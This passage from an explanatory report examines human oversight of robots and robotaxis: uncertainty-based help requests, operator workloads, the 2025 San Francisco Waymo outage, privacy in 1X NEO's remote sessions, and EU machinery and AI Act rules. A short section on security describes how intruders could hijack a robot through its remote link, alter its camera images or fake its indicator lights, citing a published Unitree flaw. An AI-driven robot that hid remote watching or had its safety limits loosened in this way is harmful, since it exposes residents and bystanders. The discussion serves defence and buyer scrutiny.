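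The table gives the results on real robots. The comparison method also uses the model's probabilities but has no calibration step. It adds up the probabilities of the most likely options until they pass a fixed total.

| Task | Method | Right plan | Task completed | Help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting toy food, target 75% | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| | Without calibration | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
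| | Never asks | 41% | 38% | None |
| Office kitchen, target 85% | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| | Without calibration | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| | Never asks | 62% | 51% | None |

Asking for help nearly doubled the share of sorting tasks that the robot completed, but a person had to answer at least one question in 92% of those trials. Ren and colleagues had made the instructions ambiguous on purpose, so a robot doing routine work should ask much less often. When they replaced the kitchen robot's language model with a weaker one, GPT-3.5, the plans still met the target, but only because the software asked for help in 86% of cases.

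### Why the guarantee weakens in an unfamiliar place

Suppose the robot moves from the office kitchen to a home with unfamiliar appliances, and the right option falls below the threshold 40% of the time instead of 15%. The robot would fail at 40% of its tasks and might not ask for help any more often. The owner could restore the guarantee by collecting new examples in that home. Labelling 400 examples took the researchers an hour and a half for single-step tasks and about four hours for longer ones. That is little work for a warehouse, but a household would have to repeat it whenever the things in the home changed much.

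The guarantee is also an average over all tasks, so it counts putting a cup in the wrong drawer the same as putting metal in a microwave. A robot could meet an 85% target while making most of its mistakes with metal bowls. An owner should therefore require the robot to ask before certain actions, even when the model's confidence is high.

Several other assumptions can fail. In the office kitchen, the robot chose a right plan 87% of the time but completed only 76% of the tasks. The guarantee doesn't cover physical failures, such as the gripper dropping the bowl. It also assumes that the text description is correct. If the vision software labels the metal bowl as plastic, the robot may not ask for help.

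When a robot asks for help, the person also has to give the right answer. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, describes an incident involving a driverless car from Waymo, the US robotaxi company. According to US accident investigators, the car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. Waymo says its cars can reject a remote assistant's suggestion, but this check doesn't catch every error.

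### Looking for uncertainty in the movements

KnowNo needs a short list of options, but a VLA outputs movements. A VLA can choose the correct bowl and still reach for it badly, so later research looks for warning signs in the policy itself. *INSIGHT* (2025) generates requests for help while a VLA is running. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) looks for signals of failure in the robot's movements, and *VLA-FAIL* (2026) detects failures in VLAs fine-tuned for particular tasks.

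Other researchers estimate epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of relevant experience rather than from chance. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) applies small disturbances and measures how much the planned movement changes. If it changes a lot, the policy probably learned little about that situation. *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) estimates a policy's uncertainty after training, which would suit a maker that doesn't want to retrain it from scratch.

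A buyer should want to know how well such a detector works in a building its developers never used, and how long before a failure it raises the alarm. An alarm raised as the bowl leaves the gripper is too late to prevent the drop, though it can still help with the cleanup.

Sinha and colleagues suggest that a robot that asks when it is uncertain and explains what it intends to do can also help people predict its behaviour. This matters to a worker nearby, even if someone in another building answers the question.

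### How many robots one person can help

Fan-out, the number of robots that one person can supervise at once, depends on two times. Neglect time, *N*, is how long a robot can work before it needs help again, and intervention time, *I*, is how long each occasion takes the person. The upper limit is

fan-out = (*N* + *I*) / *I*

At 60 containers an hour, the speed in the Siemens test, a robot with a 98% success rate fails once every 50 minutes. If each failure takes two minutes of a person's time, one operator could serve at most 50 / 2 = 25 robots. At a success rate of 99.9%, the robot fails once every 1,000 minutes and the limit rises to 500.

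The kind of help a robot needs matters as much as its success rate. In *Teleoperation Minimizes Risk for Physical AI Ventures* (Chowdhury, 2025), an analyst at the research firm ABI distinguishes real-time control from occasional direction of a partly autonomous robot. He calls the latter telecommand, and it corresponds to remote assistance. Agility Robotics compares it to a rider on a horse. If the operator could clear each failure in 20 seconds by picking an option, one person could supervise up to 150 robots at a 98% success rate, instead of 25.

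An operator with 25 robots would have no free time, and several robots could need help at once. In a simple queue, where calls arrive at random and vary in length around an average of two minutes, the wait grows quickly as the operator gets busier.

| Robots per operator | Average wait, simple queue | Average wait if a stopped robot makes no further calls |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.3 minutes | 1.0 minute |
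| 15 | 3 minutes | 1.9 minutes |
| 20 | 8 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| 25 | Grows without limit | 6.4 minutes |

The simple queue overestimates waiting times for a small fleet because it assumes calls keep arriving at the same rate even while several robots are standing still. The last column corrects for this, but with 20 robots, each would still spend about a tenth of its time waiting for or receiving help.

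Robots wait less when operators share calls. In the simple queue, a robot waits eight minutes on average if each operator has 20 robots of their own, but 3.6 minutes if two operators share 40 robots. With ten operators sharing 200 robots, the average wait falls to about 25 seconds. A large maker can therefore run a remote centre more efficiently than a small factory can, although the person who answers may never have seen the site.

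All these figures assume that the robot notices every failure, that a remote operator can fix each one in two minutes, and that the operator takes no breaks. If the operator first needs a minute to work out what happened, the limit at 98% falls from 25 robots to 16. Some failures, such as a container bursting open on the floor, need someone on site.

Each operator also has to supervise enough robots to make up for their slowness. Chowdhury notes that remotely operated robots create value only if they produce more than one worker's output for each operator. Kuavo works at about 40% of a skilled worker's pace, so an operator supervising two robots would get about 80% of one skilled worker's output from them, and an operator supervising three would get about 120%.

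### False alarms can matter more than failures

The calculation so far includes only calls about real failures. Suppose a detector catches 90% of failures but also raises an alarm in 5% of successful attempts, and each alarm takes two minutes to check. A robot with a 98% success rate would then call about once an hour for a real failure and almost three times an hour for a false alarm. One operator could serve seven robots instead of 25. The detector would also miss about one failure per robot every eight hours.

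Making the robots' movements more reliable wouldn't let one person supervise many more of them. At a 99.9% success rate, the same detector would limit the operator to nine robots, instead of the 500 possible without false alarms, because nearly every call would be a false alarm. For one person to supervise even 250 such robots, the detector could raise only about one false alarm per 1,000 successful attempts. As policies improve, the number of people the fleet needs will therefore depend more on the quality of the detector.

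A less sensitive detector raises fewer false alarms but misses more real failures. A site could accept more missed failures for crooked containers, which the next machine on the line may catch, and keep a more sensitive setting for dangerous steps such as moving a hot pan.

### When every robot calls at once

The queue model applies only if robots fail independently, which is not the case when a network fault or a bad update stops many of them. If 20 robots stop together and the operator needs two minutes for each, the average wait is 19 minutes and the last robot waits 38. If robots were reliable enough for one person to supervise 500, and all 500 stopped together, the average wait would be more than eight hours. An update that lowered the success rate of those 500 robots from 99.9% to 98% would require at least 20 operators instead of one.

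Robotaxis have already run into the problem of many machines needing help at once. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco and switched off traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a remote assistant a request to confirm that it is safe to cross. Waymo (2025) says that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in these requests created a backlog. In a filing with California's regulator, Waymo reports that 829 of its vehicles operated in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m., and that a car that sends such a request waits until somebody deals with it.

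*SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stops of two minutes or longer. San Francisco's own filing lists three events in which the cars directly affected the fire department's response. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called Waymo's emergency services hotline 31 times, and that emergency staff waited on hold for 53 minutes in at least one case.

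Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless cars at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault. The distinction is useful for humanoids. Each car worked roughly as intended when it stopped and asked for help, and the trouble arose because hundreds did so when the company had only enough staff for an ordinary day.

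Baidu's robotaxi outage in Wuhan on 31 March had a different cause, which police called a "system failure". Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) reports that at least 100 Apollo Go cars were affected. Caixin Global (2026) adds that some passengers were stranded on an expressway and that there were minor collisions but no injuries.

Hiring enough operators for the worst day would cancel most of the savings, so a fleet needs other protections. Automatic safe states and gradual updates help, and operators should be able to answer many robots with the same question at once. The order of the answers matters too. Stanford CIS points out that some of the San Francisco robotaxis were blocking others, and that remote assistance may struggle to clear such a jam if it treats each vehicle independently. Stopped humanoids in a warehouse aisle could block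 one another in the same way. If the network is down, remote staff can't help, so workers on site need the authority and equipment to move a 129-kilogram robot.

### What robotaxi companies say about their staff

Robotaxis offer the best public comparison for a large robot fleet. In February 2026, Senator Markey asked seven US companies about their remote staff, and all seven, including Aurora (2026), replied by letter. The table combines these letters with later answers to his office. The delay is a signal's one-way travel time between the vehicle and the remote worker.

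| Company | Remote staff on duty | Shift | One-way delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora (trucks) | Not given | 12 hours | Not given |
| May Mobility | "Relatively small number" employed | 7¾ hours, with a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked | 100–140 ms; 500 ms at worst |
| Motional | Not given | Not given | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms back |
| Nuro | Not given | Not given | 200 ms |
| Tesla | Not given | 7.5 hours of active work | Not given |
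| Waymo | About 70 | For example, 5 a.m. to 2 p.m. | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms from abroad |
| Zoox | Not given | Not given | 333 ms at worst |

Only Waymo gave figures that can be used to calculate the number of vehicles per assistant. In February, it had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43 (Waymo, 2026). Software sends each request to an available assistant with the right training, usually for a few seconds, so assistants don't each watch 43 cars.

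The staffing figure also implies an upper limit on how much help the cars receive. Seventy people on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week. Spread over more than 400,000 weekly trips, that is at most about one minute and 45 seconds a trip, assuming the assistants are always busy. The staffing figure excludes the mechanics, cleaners and roadside crews who also keep the fleet running.

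All seven companies refused to tell the senator how often their vehicles need help. May Mobility argued that such figures aren't standardised and could mislead. Waymo wrote that the number of requests is a poor measure because the car resolves the vast majority before anyone answers. This is a fair objection to counting requests, but it doesn't apply to publishing the minutes of human help per hour of driving, because that figure would exclude requests nobody answered.

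A humanoid maker can't simply copy Waymo's ratio. A car that stops in a quiet street can wait for some time without becoming more dangerous, though stopping on an expressway or in front of a fire engine can be dangerous. A two-legged humanoid uses power just to stay upright, and its arms may be holding a container above someone's workplace. If it waited eight minutes for an answer in that position, a motor fault or an empty battery could bring down both the robot and its load. It should put the container down and sit before it asks. Some jobs don't allow this, such as holding a door open for someone in a wheelchair, because the robot can't let go while it waits.

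Self-driving cars also need help with a narrower range of problems than household robots do. Most of their requests concern whether to go and which path to take, whereas a household robot might need help with a zip, a medicine bottle or a frightened dog. Motional reports that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by 2026, after it improved the cars' ability to change lanes and avoid obstacles. A humanoid with hundreds of tasks has no single type of problem that would reduce its requests for help as much if solved.

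### What people do badly as supervisors

People are poor at the constant watching that an employer might use to catch robots' confident mistakes. In experiments published in 1948, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a pointer move around a blank clock face for two hours and report the occasional double jump. They missed roughly one jump in six in the first half hour and about one in four after that.

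Reliable robots are even duller to supervise because they rarely fail. At a 99.9% success rate, a person watching one robot would see a failure about once in 17 hours of work, or every other shift. May Mobility gives its staff a break after 75 minutes, which would be too late for a watcher whose attention fades within 30 minutes, although its staff mainly respond to the vehicles' proposals. An employer can measure how many failures watchers miss by mixing recordings of real failures into the live video and counting how many they report. This also gives the watchers more failures to find.

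People can also trust a robot too much. In a 2016 experiment at the Georgia Institute of Technology, a robot led 26 people to a meeting room, performing badly on the way for half of them. When smoke and an alarm then simulated a fire, all 26 followed the robot instead of leaving by the door they had come in through. The group was small and the emergency was staged, but the result shows that people don't always become cautious after just seeing a robot make mistakes.

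If 98 of every 100 proposals from a robot are right, a remote assistant who approves them all without looking will be right 98% of the time and will clear the queue faster than a careful colleague. A robot maker that measured only handling time would reward this. Waymo measures its assistants on correctness as well as handling time. A maker could also hide the robot's preferred option until the assistant has chosen one, at least for dangerous steps.

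An operator who takes over also needs time to understand the situation. In a 2014 driving-simulator study at the University of Leeds, drivers who took back control from an automated car needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again. Those drivers were already sitting in the car, whereas a teleoperator who connects to a humanoid mid-task may not know what it is holding, who is in the room or what just went wrong. It would help to have the robot in a stable position and show the operator the last half minute of video before the operator moves anything.

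Delay makes direct control harder. If signals take 250 milliseconds in each direction, a command reaches the robot half a second after the event that prompted it, even if the operator reacts instantly. A robot hand moving at half a metre a second covers 25 centimetres in that time. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites a 2019 study suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and adds that no research has established a limit for remote assistance.

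Tesla addresses the problem by restricting speed. Its remote staff can take direct control of a robotaxi only as a last resort and when it is moving at 2 miles an hour or less, and they can't drive it faster than 10 miles an hour. A humanoid's safety controller could enforce similar limits on arm speed during teleoperation.

### Hazards that no remote person can stop

Suppose a remote operator is already watching the right robot when a danger appears. The video takes a quarter of a second to arrive, the operator takes a second to recognise the danger and press the stop button, and the command takes another quarter of a second to reach the robot. The robot begins to stop 1.5 seconds after the danger appears, at the earliest. The times in the table are rough calculations for simple cases.

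| Hazard | Time until harm | Can a remote watcher prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| A container slips from a height of one metre | 0.45 seconds | No |
| An arm moving at one metre a second hits someone half a metre away | 0.5 seconds | No |
| The robot falls after leaning five degrees | Little more than a second | No |
| The robot walks at one metre a second into someone two metres away | 2 seconds | Only with perfect attention and a very short stopping distance |
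| A pan overheats on the stove | Minutes | Yes, if the queue is short |
| The robot leaves bleach in a mop bucket | Minutes to days | Yes, if someone notices |

For the first four hazards, protection has to come from the robot's design and its automatic safety functions. Remote supervision does not protect against a blow from the arm, even if an employer lists it as the protective measure. People are more useful for the last two hazards, where the danger depends on what things are and there is time to think. But the robot is least likely to call for help in these cases, because nothing has gone wrong with its movements.

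### What humanoid makers publish

The makers' deployment records include success rates and operating hours but hardly any figures on human help. Agility, Leju and Humanoid haven't published how often people intervene, and neither has Tesla for Optimus. Figure says its robot needed no human intervention in a four-minute film but gives no intervention rate for its work at BMW. 1X says its staff can guide NEO through difficult chores but doesn't say how often or for how long.

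Some of the missing figures almost certainly exist. Agility's Arc software shows customers the mean time between incidents, and 1X has to schedule its remote staff. Makers have a reason to keep the figures private, because investors may take human help as a sign that the technology isn't ready. Chowdhury recalls that Tesla was heavily criticized after people remotely operated its Optimus robots at an event in October 2024. He advises makers to sell teleoperation openly as a guarantee that the work will get done, and thinks it may become permanent because general-purpose humanoids have to master such a broad range of tasks. If he is right, price comparisons should include the cost of operators from the start.

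The most useful single figure would be the minutes of human help per robot-hour, including false alarms and repairs. If each robot needs 2.4 minutes of help an hour, one person could in theory supervise 25 robots, and a buyer can work out the labour cost. Makers should give separate figures for remote answers, teleoperation and technician visits, because their costs differ greatly. They should also report the longest wait for help, the largest number of robots that stopped at once, and the share of failures that people discovered before the robot reported anything.

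During a trial, a customer can record every minute its own staff spend on the robot. It can't see the time the maker's remote staff spend, so the contract has to require the maker to log every remote session and share the logs.

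## What does remote help mean for the people in a home?

Through the robot's camera, a remote operator helping in a home sees the residents, their letters and the medicine by the sink, rather than the shelves and containers of a warehouse. 1X's NEO is the clearest case because 1X openly sells remote help as a feature, called Expert Mode. It isn't clear that any customer has a NEO yet, so most of what follows describes the service as 1X has promised it.

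### A remote session from start to finish

SMARTmania and the Russian technology magazine Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) describe a session in similar terms:

1. The owner chooses a chore and a time in the app.
2. At that time, the owner lets the 1X "Expert" in with a voice command or on the phone.
3. Rings of light where NEO's ears would be change colour to show that a person is in control.
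4. The expert puts on a virtual-reality headset, looks through two wide-angle cameras at about the height of an adult's eyes, and does the chore with the robot's hands.
5. 1X uses the session to train its AI model, unless the owner has refused.

The operator can hear the home as well as see it, according to Red Hot Cyber. 1X's product page, *NEO*, lists four microphones. It also offers owners control of NEO from anywhere in the world through the app and a headset, so the person looking through the cameras may be a relative rather than an employee.

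### What each promise leaves exposed

| 1X's promise | What remains exposed |
|---|---|
| The software can blur people | Voices, letters, medicine and the rest of the room |
| The owner can mark rooms as off limits | Whatever the cameras see through an open door |
| Experts are 1X employees in the United States | Recordings that other people may review elsewhere |
| The owner approves each session | Everyone else in the home |
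| The owner can refuse to share data for training | The live view, and data that NEO sends while working alone |

Software has to detect a person before it can blur them, and it may miss a child half hidden under a table. Each of NEO's cameras takes up to 90 images a second, or 162,000 in half an hour. At that rate, software that misses one image in 1,000 would leave 162 clear images of someone who was in view of a camera the whole time. If the robot does the blurring, clear images never have to leave the home, but if 1X's servers do it, an employee or hacker might access the originals.

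Accounts of the forbidden rooms differ. In Unpublished's *NEO the first 'consumer-ready humanoid robot' will do your chores* (2025), the operator can't send the robot into them. SMARTmania reports that NEO doesn't enter them at all, so it won't clean a protected bathroom even when it is working alone. The stricter version protects more privacy but leaves the cleaning of those rooms to the owner.

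The promise about American operators doesn't cover who sees the recordings later. In 2020, development versions of iRobot's Roomba vacuum cleaner photographed testers' homes, and hired workers in Venezuela labelled the objects in the pictures. Some pictures, including one of a woman on a toilet, ended up in closed social media groups. The testers had agreed to the data collection, and iRobot and the labelling company called the sharing a breach of contract. Sinha and colleagues cite this case in a discussion of attacks on robots, but according to SMARTmania, nobody had to break in. Encryption wouldn't have stopped workers who were supposed to see the pictures from sharing them, but deleting images of people before sending the rest to the workers might have kept those images private.

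Sharing data for training is optional. TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* quotes 1X as saying that "you can always opt out" and that it doesn't build profiles from the data or sell it. But chief executive Bernt Børnich told the Wall Street Journal that people who buy NEO accept a "social contract" because 1X needs their data to improve the robot. Both can be true if the choice covers only training, because an expert still has to see the kitchen to work in it remotely. Even without an expert, NEO sometimes sends sensor data to 1X's servers to complete a chore, although 1X says it doesn't store that data there.

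1X's published terms contain little about these promises. Its *Privacy Policy* (2025), dated the day before pre-orders opened, deals mainly with visitors to the website. It has no section on video or sound from the robot, sets no fixed period for deleting data, and allows 1X to give information to the police when it believes in good faith that this is appropriate. If 1X is sold or goes bankrupt, customers' information may be sold too. Under 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025), product information on the website is a "general illustration", not a warranty. Customers see the full terms of sale when they buy, and can get their deposit back until 14 days after 1X invites them to order. They can use that time to check whether the contract includes the blurring and the forbidden rooms.

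Journalists have tested NEO's ability to do chores more closely than its privacy controls. Компьютерра reports that the podcast Hard Fork tried NEO after the Wall Street Journal did, and that the robot failed to pick an object up from the floor and needed a person to finish its tasks. No one has published an audit of the blurring, the forbidden rooms or 1X's access records. An auditor could have volunteers walk past the robot and count the unblurred images, ask an operator to try to steer the robot into a forbidden room, and compare 1X's list of sessions with the traffic on the home's internet connection.

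### People who didn't buy the robot

The pre-order terms bind the person who places the order, but the robot also films people who never saw those terms. The launch announcement, *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025), lists opening the door to guests among NEO's abilities from the first day, so a visitor may meet the robot before meeting anyone who lives there. It also says that NEO responds only when someone addresses it and that it remembers earlier conversations. To notice when someone addresses it, NEO has to process sound before anyone speaks to it, and a guest can't tell what it will remember.

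A guest won't learn much from a coloured ring if nobody has explained the colours, and a blind guest can't see it. The robot could instead say aloud that an operator is connected, and repeat this when somebody new comes into the room. Anyone nearby should be able to stop the operator's view as well as the robot's movements, because a guest can't undo what the operator has already seen.

Parents usually decide for young children, but a teenager has a reasonable claim to keep the robot out of their bedroom. 1X states in its privacy policy that its website isn't directed at children and that it doesn't knowingly collect their information. That may be accurate for a website, but a robot that tidies a family home will film children every day unless something prevents it.

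Carers and cleaners are in a weaker position because they might lose the job if they object. A carer may be helping someone wash when the robot comes in, so both people need to agree to the session. The recording could also help train a robot to do the carer's work. Households should tell workers about the robot before their first shift and schedule remote sessions for when the workers are not there. Running sessions when the home is empty protects everyone's privacy, but then no one can press the stop button.

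Remote control by the owner creates a different risk. After a separation, a former partner who still has the login could use the robot to look around the home and follow the person who stayed. Residents need a way to remove an old account without its holder's cooperation. The lights and spoken warning should work the same way whoever is in control.

### Why makers keep the operators out of sight

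1X's openness is unusual. SMARTmania notes that when Elon Musk spoke on stage at Tesla's Optimus event in October 2024, he didn't mention the remote operators. Just Tech's *Behind the Curtain* argues that robots at demonstrations seemed autonomous because their operators were hidden behind the stage. The intensive training those operators needed went unacknowledged. The article also describes a race in which four engineers accompanied one team's humanoid, two to steer it and two to support a frame that would catch it if it fell.

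Makers have a financial reason to play this work down, because investors hope they can sell thousands of robots without hiring thousands of operators. If each of 10,000 homes used half an hour of expert help a day, 1X would need 5,000 hours of work daily, or 625 eight-hour shifts. At $20 an hour, the help would cost about $300 a month for each home, out of a $499 subscription. These are invented figures, but they suggest why a maker might later limit the sessions or hire operators in countries with lower wages, as the cleaning service Gatsby did in Mexico.

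Teleoperated demonstrations are honest as long as the audience knows who controlled the robot. A buyer who sees NEO fold a shirt under remote control learns that its hands can fold shirts. If NEO folded the shirt on its own, the buyer could also expect it to fold laundry at home without a stranger watching.

1X hasn't specified which functions will work fully autonomously, according to OODAloop. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* suggests that NEO probably can't handle tasks longer than 30 seconds alone. A remote expert would then do most of the housework, but the 30-second limit is a journalist's rule of thumb, not a measurement. If 1X published how many minutes of expert help a typical household uses each month, buyers could judge how often someone would be looking into their home.

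1X promises that its experts will have less to do over time. In January 2026, it presented a world model that generates a short video of a chore and turns it into movements. SMARTmania reports that NEO ironed a shirt and scrubbed a plate this way in demonstrations, but had trouble pouring. The model needed 12 seconds to plan five seconds of movement, so five minutes of movement would take 12 minutes to plan. Open Forum's *The washingbot diaries* accepts that worries about remote workers may fade, but argues that a sophisticated robot will inevitably collect intimate data about the people it lives with. With fewer experts, fewer strangers would watch live, but the robot would still have cameras and microphones in the home.

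### The remote link as a way in

An expert in California can move NEO's arms only because the robot accepts commands from outside the home. An intruder who got into the owner's account, the connection or 1X's own systems might be able to do the same. Sinha and colleagues warn of attackers who send unauthorized movements, intercept the robot's video, or alter its camera images, for example by removing a warning sign. A hacked doorbell camera can show a burglar that a house is empty, but a hacked robot that opens doors could also let the burglar in.

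Researchers have found a serious weakness in another maker's humanoid. In September 2025, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published a flaw in several Unitree robots, including the G1 humanoid, that could let somebody nearby take control. A compromised robot could then attack others within wireless range. This doesn't show that NEO has a similar flaw, and 1X's privacy policy makes the usual statement that no system is completely secure. Buyers can still ask whether the maker follows a few general principles:

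- Remote access opens only after the owner approves it, and expires when the session ends.
- Operators and owners need more than a password to log in, and the connection is encrypted.
- No remote user can loosen the limits on speed, force and forbidden rooms.
- A switch on the robot cuts the remote link, and the robot then puts down what it is holding and sits.
- The owner can read a record of every connection, and operators can't delete it.
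- The maker accepts reports of flaws from outsiders and commits to a number of years of security updates.

The ring lights need protection too. If ordinary software controls them, an intruder who takes over that software could keep the usual colour while watching. A separate circuit that turns on a light whenever video leaves the robot would be harder to bypass. Børnich also says NEO can't pick up hot, sharp or very heavy things, according to Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*. If this is a software rule rather than a physical limit of the hands, it protects people from an intruder only if the intruder can't change it.

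### How an operator differs from a cleaner

Defenders of remote help point out that people already let cleaners, plumbers and carers into their homes, often after checking little more than a few reviews, and that a remote operator can't pocket their valuables. The Robot Report advises 1X to make teleoperation the product, with remote workers running humanoids in homes, hotels and eldercare facilities. It adds that 1X would have to be open about when a person is in control. Компьютерра calls the current arrangement the most honest route to a real household robot, because simulators can't reproduce the variety of real homes.

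Some disabled people may prefer a teleoperated robot to a visitor. Someone who drops a phone out of reach at three in the morning needs two minutes of help, and no agency would send a carer for that. Others may find it less embarrassing to have a machine pick up their underwear, even if a person is operating it. These preferences are plausible, but makers should ask disabled people about them instead of assuming them. NEO's sessions also don't yet suit someone who drops a phone at night, because owners have to schedule them. Remote work can also create jobs for disabled people. In *Building the Human Layer*, the blogger alexandraoxenoid describes a Tokyo café where people with severe disabilities such as paralysis operate the robots.

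A cleaner may remember an embarrassing letter, but NEO's cameras can record it, and the recording can reach people the resident has never met. Residents can also see where a cleaner is looking and ask her to leave the room, and they know whom to complain about. A remote operator might work in many homes in a week. The NESS (2025), a sceptics' site, asks whether NEO is just an expensive domestic helper. At $30 an hour, the $499 monthly subscription would pay for more than 16 hours of cleaning by someone who already knows how to do the work.

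The Robot Report also recommends that 1X protect operators' anonymity. This is reasonable because a customer could harass an operator whose name they knew, but it also makes operators harder to hold accountable than a cleaner whose name the resident knows. 1X could give each operator a permanent number and let residents choose a few they trust. A resident who felt uncomfortable with one could then refuse that operator's next session without learning their name.

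## Who answers for harm, and what does the law require of human overseers?

If each remote operator has a permanent number, an investigator can find out who was helping a robot when it injured somebody. That doesn't settle who should answer for the injury, because the maker, the software supplier and the employer all made decisions before the operator connected. European law places most duties on makers and employers, while the United States relies more on workplace insurance and lawsuits. Under both systems, an overseer can still be blamed for harm they had no real chance to prevent.

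### One accident and six parties

Suppose a humanoid robot starts work in a European warehouse in February 2027. In March, the maker retrains the robot's control policy and installs the new version overnight. The next morning, the robot can't free a container from a shelf and sends a help request to a remote operator. The operator, who is on call for 25 robots, picks an edge for it to grip. The robot pulls, the container comes loose, and the arm swings back and breaks the wrist of a worker half a metre away.

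The arm reaches her in half a second, too fast for a remote operator to stop it. The operator might still have been careless to answer without checking who was nearby.

| Party | What an investigator could ask | Records that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | Did it test the new policy near people, and did the force limiter work? | Test results for both versions; joint forces; safety controller log |
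| Model supplier | Did its model have a known fault, and did it warn the maker? | Model version; list of known limitations; messages between the companies |
| Integrator, which fitted the robot into the warehouse | Why could a person stand within reach of the arm? | Risk assessment; layout drawings |
| Employer | Did it train the worker and act on earlier near misses? | Training records; near-miss reports |
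| Remote operator | What was visible, and how many other robots were waiting? | The video as the operator saw it; the options offered; the queue |
| Injured worker | Did she understand the warnings, and could she have done her job from further away? | Site video; her instructions; witness accounts |

These records need a common clock. If the robot's clock runs two seconds ahead of the operator's, it may be impossible to tell whether the worker stepped into view before or after the operator answered.

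Investigators can test whether the retraining caused the swing by replaying the recorded sensor data many times through the old and new versions of the policy. If the old version produces the same swing just as often, the retraining probably didn't cause it. This works only if the maker kept the old weights and the robot saved its sensor data.

### What European machinery law asks of the maker

*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027. It requires manufacturers to assess a machine's risks, reduce them and declare that the machine complies. The assessment must include foreseeable hazards from "self-evolving" behaviour. The regulation's list of definitions doesn't include this term, but it roughly means that a machine changes how it acts as it learns. The term clearly covers a policy that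 updates its own weights in the warehouse, but it is less clear whether it covers one that the maker retrains and then freezes before installation.

The classification matters because an outside body must assess self-evolving systems that use machine learning to perform safety functions, and the assessment covers only those systems. If a learned detector stops the robot when people approach, an outside body may have to assess it. The policy that moves the arm might not need outside assessment if a conventional force limiter protects people.

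A self-evolving robot must also stay within its "defined task and movement space", and neither learning nor an operator may change its safety settings in a way that could create a hazard. This is easy to apply to a robot that moves containers. For a robot that accepts any instruction, the maker must decide how broad a defined task can be, and the regulation sets no limit.

Retraining can also change who counts as the manufacturer. Under the European Union's rules, a business that makes a "substantial modification" takes on the manufacturer's duties. A change counts only if the manufacturer didn't foresee or plan it and if it creates a new hazard or increases a risk. The change must also require either new protective devices that involve changing the machine's safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

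The maker planned the overnight update and so remains responsible for it. If the warehouse had retrained the robot with its own demonstrations against the maker's instructions, the warehouse might have become the legal manufacturer. But a change that made the arm pull harder without requiring any new protection would not have made the warehouse the manufacturer, even if someone was hurt as a result.

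Some home robots may fall outside the regulation. It excludes household appliances that EU rules on low-voltage or radio equipment already cover, and it doesn't specify whether a humanoid such as NEO counts as an appliance.

### What a remote supervisor may do

The Machinery Regulation has separate rules for autonomous mobile machinery, which performs its essential safety functions without an operator's permanent involvement. Where supervision is relevant, the supervisor may use the supervisory function only to stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and state. The supervisor may do this only while the machine's protective devices are working and its movement and working area are visible, directly or on a screen. The machine must alert the supervisor to dangers that require intervention, and it must not operate when the supervisory function is off.

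Picking an edge for the robot to grip isn't among the permitted actions. The maker would probably have to offer it as a separate remote-control mode, which has different rules, such as a requirement that the machine stop automatically if the operator loses control or a validation signal doesn't arrive in time. The regulation has no obvious category for a person who answers a robot's question and leaves the robot to work out the movement, so a maker can't be certain which rules apply to remote assistance.

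An immediate stop suits a cart better than a walking robot. But elsewhere the regulation requires that emergency stops create no additional risks, and it allows them to trigger protective movements. A humanoid that sits down before cutting the power could meet that requirement.

The most useful rule for the accident requires an autonomous mobile machine's control system to perform its safety functions by itself, even when a supervisor has given an order. A poor choice of edge should at worst have left the container stuck. Investigators should therefore ask first why the robot's own protection didn't stop the arm, and only then what the operator did.

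### Article 14 and the 2026 Omnibus

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice faults, avoid trusting it too much, override it and stop it in a safe state. Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

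Under the original act, these duties would have applied from August 2027 to a robot that needed an outside assessment under machinery law, if its AI was a safety component or the robot was itself an AI product. In July 2026 the European Union amended the act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. Article 14 no longer applies directly to AI that is high-risk because of machinery law. Instead, the European Commission must add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and they must apply by 2 August 2028.

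EUROGIP, a French organisation concerned with occupational risks in Europe, explains in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that the aim is to reorganise the duties, not to remove them. It adds that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes. One sensible aim is to spare manufacturers from assessing the same person detector under two laws.

The Commission must carry over requirements that include risk management, logging, human oversight, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. Article 26 is not among them. That makes sense for a law that mainly regulates manufacturers, but a robot could come with a well-designed stop button while no AI rule requires the employer to give the person who operates it enough training or authority.

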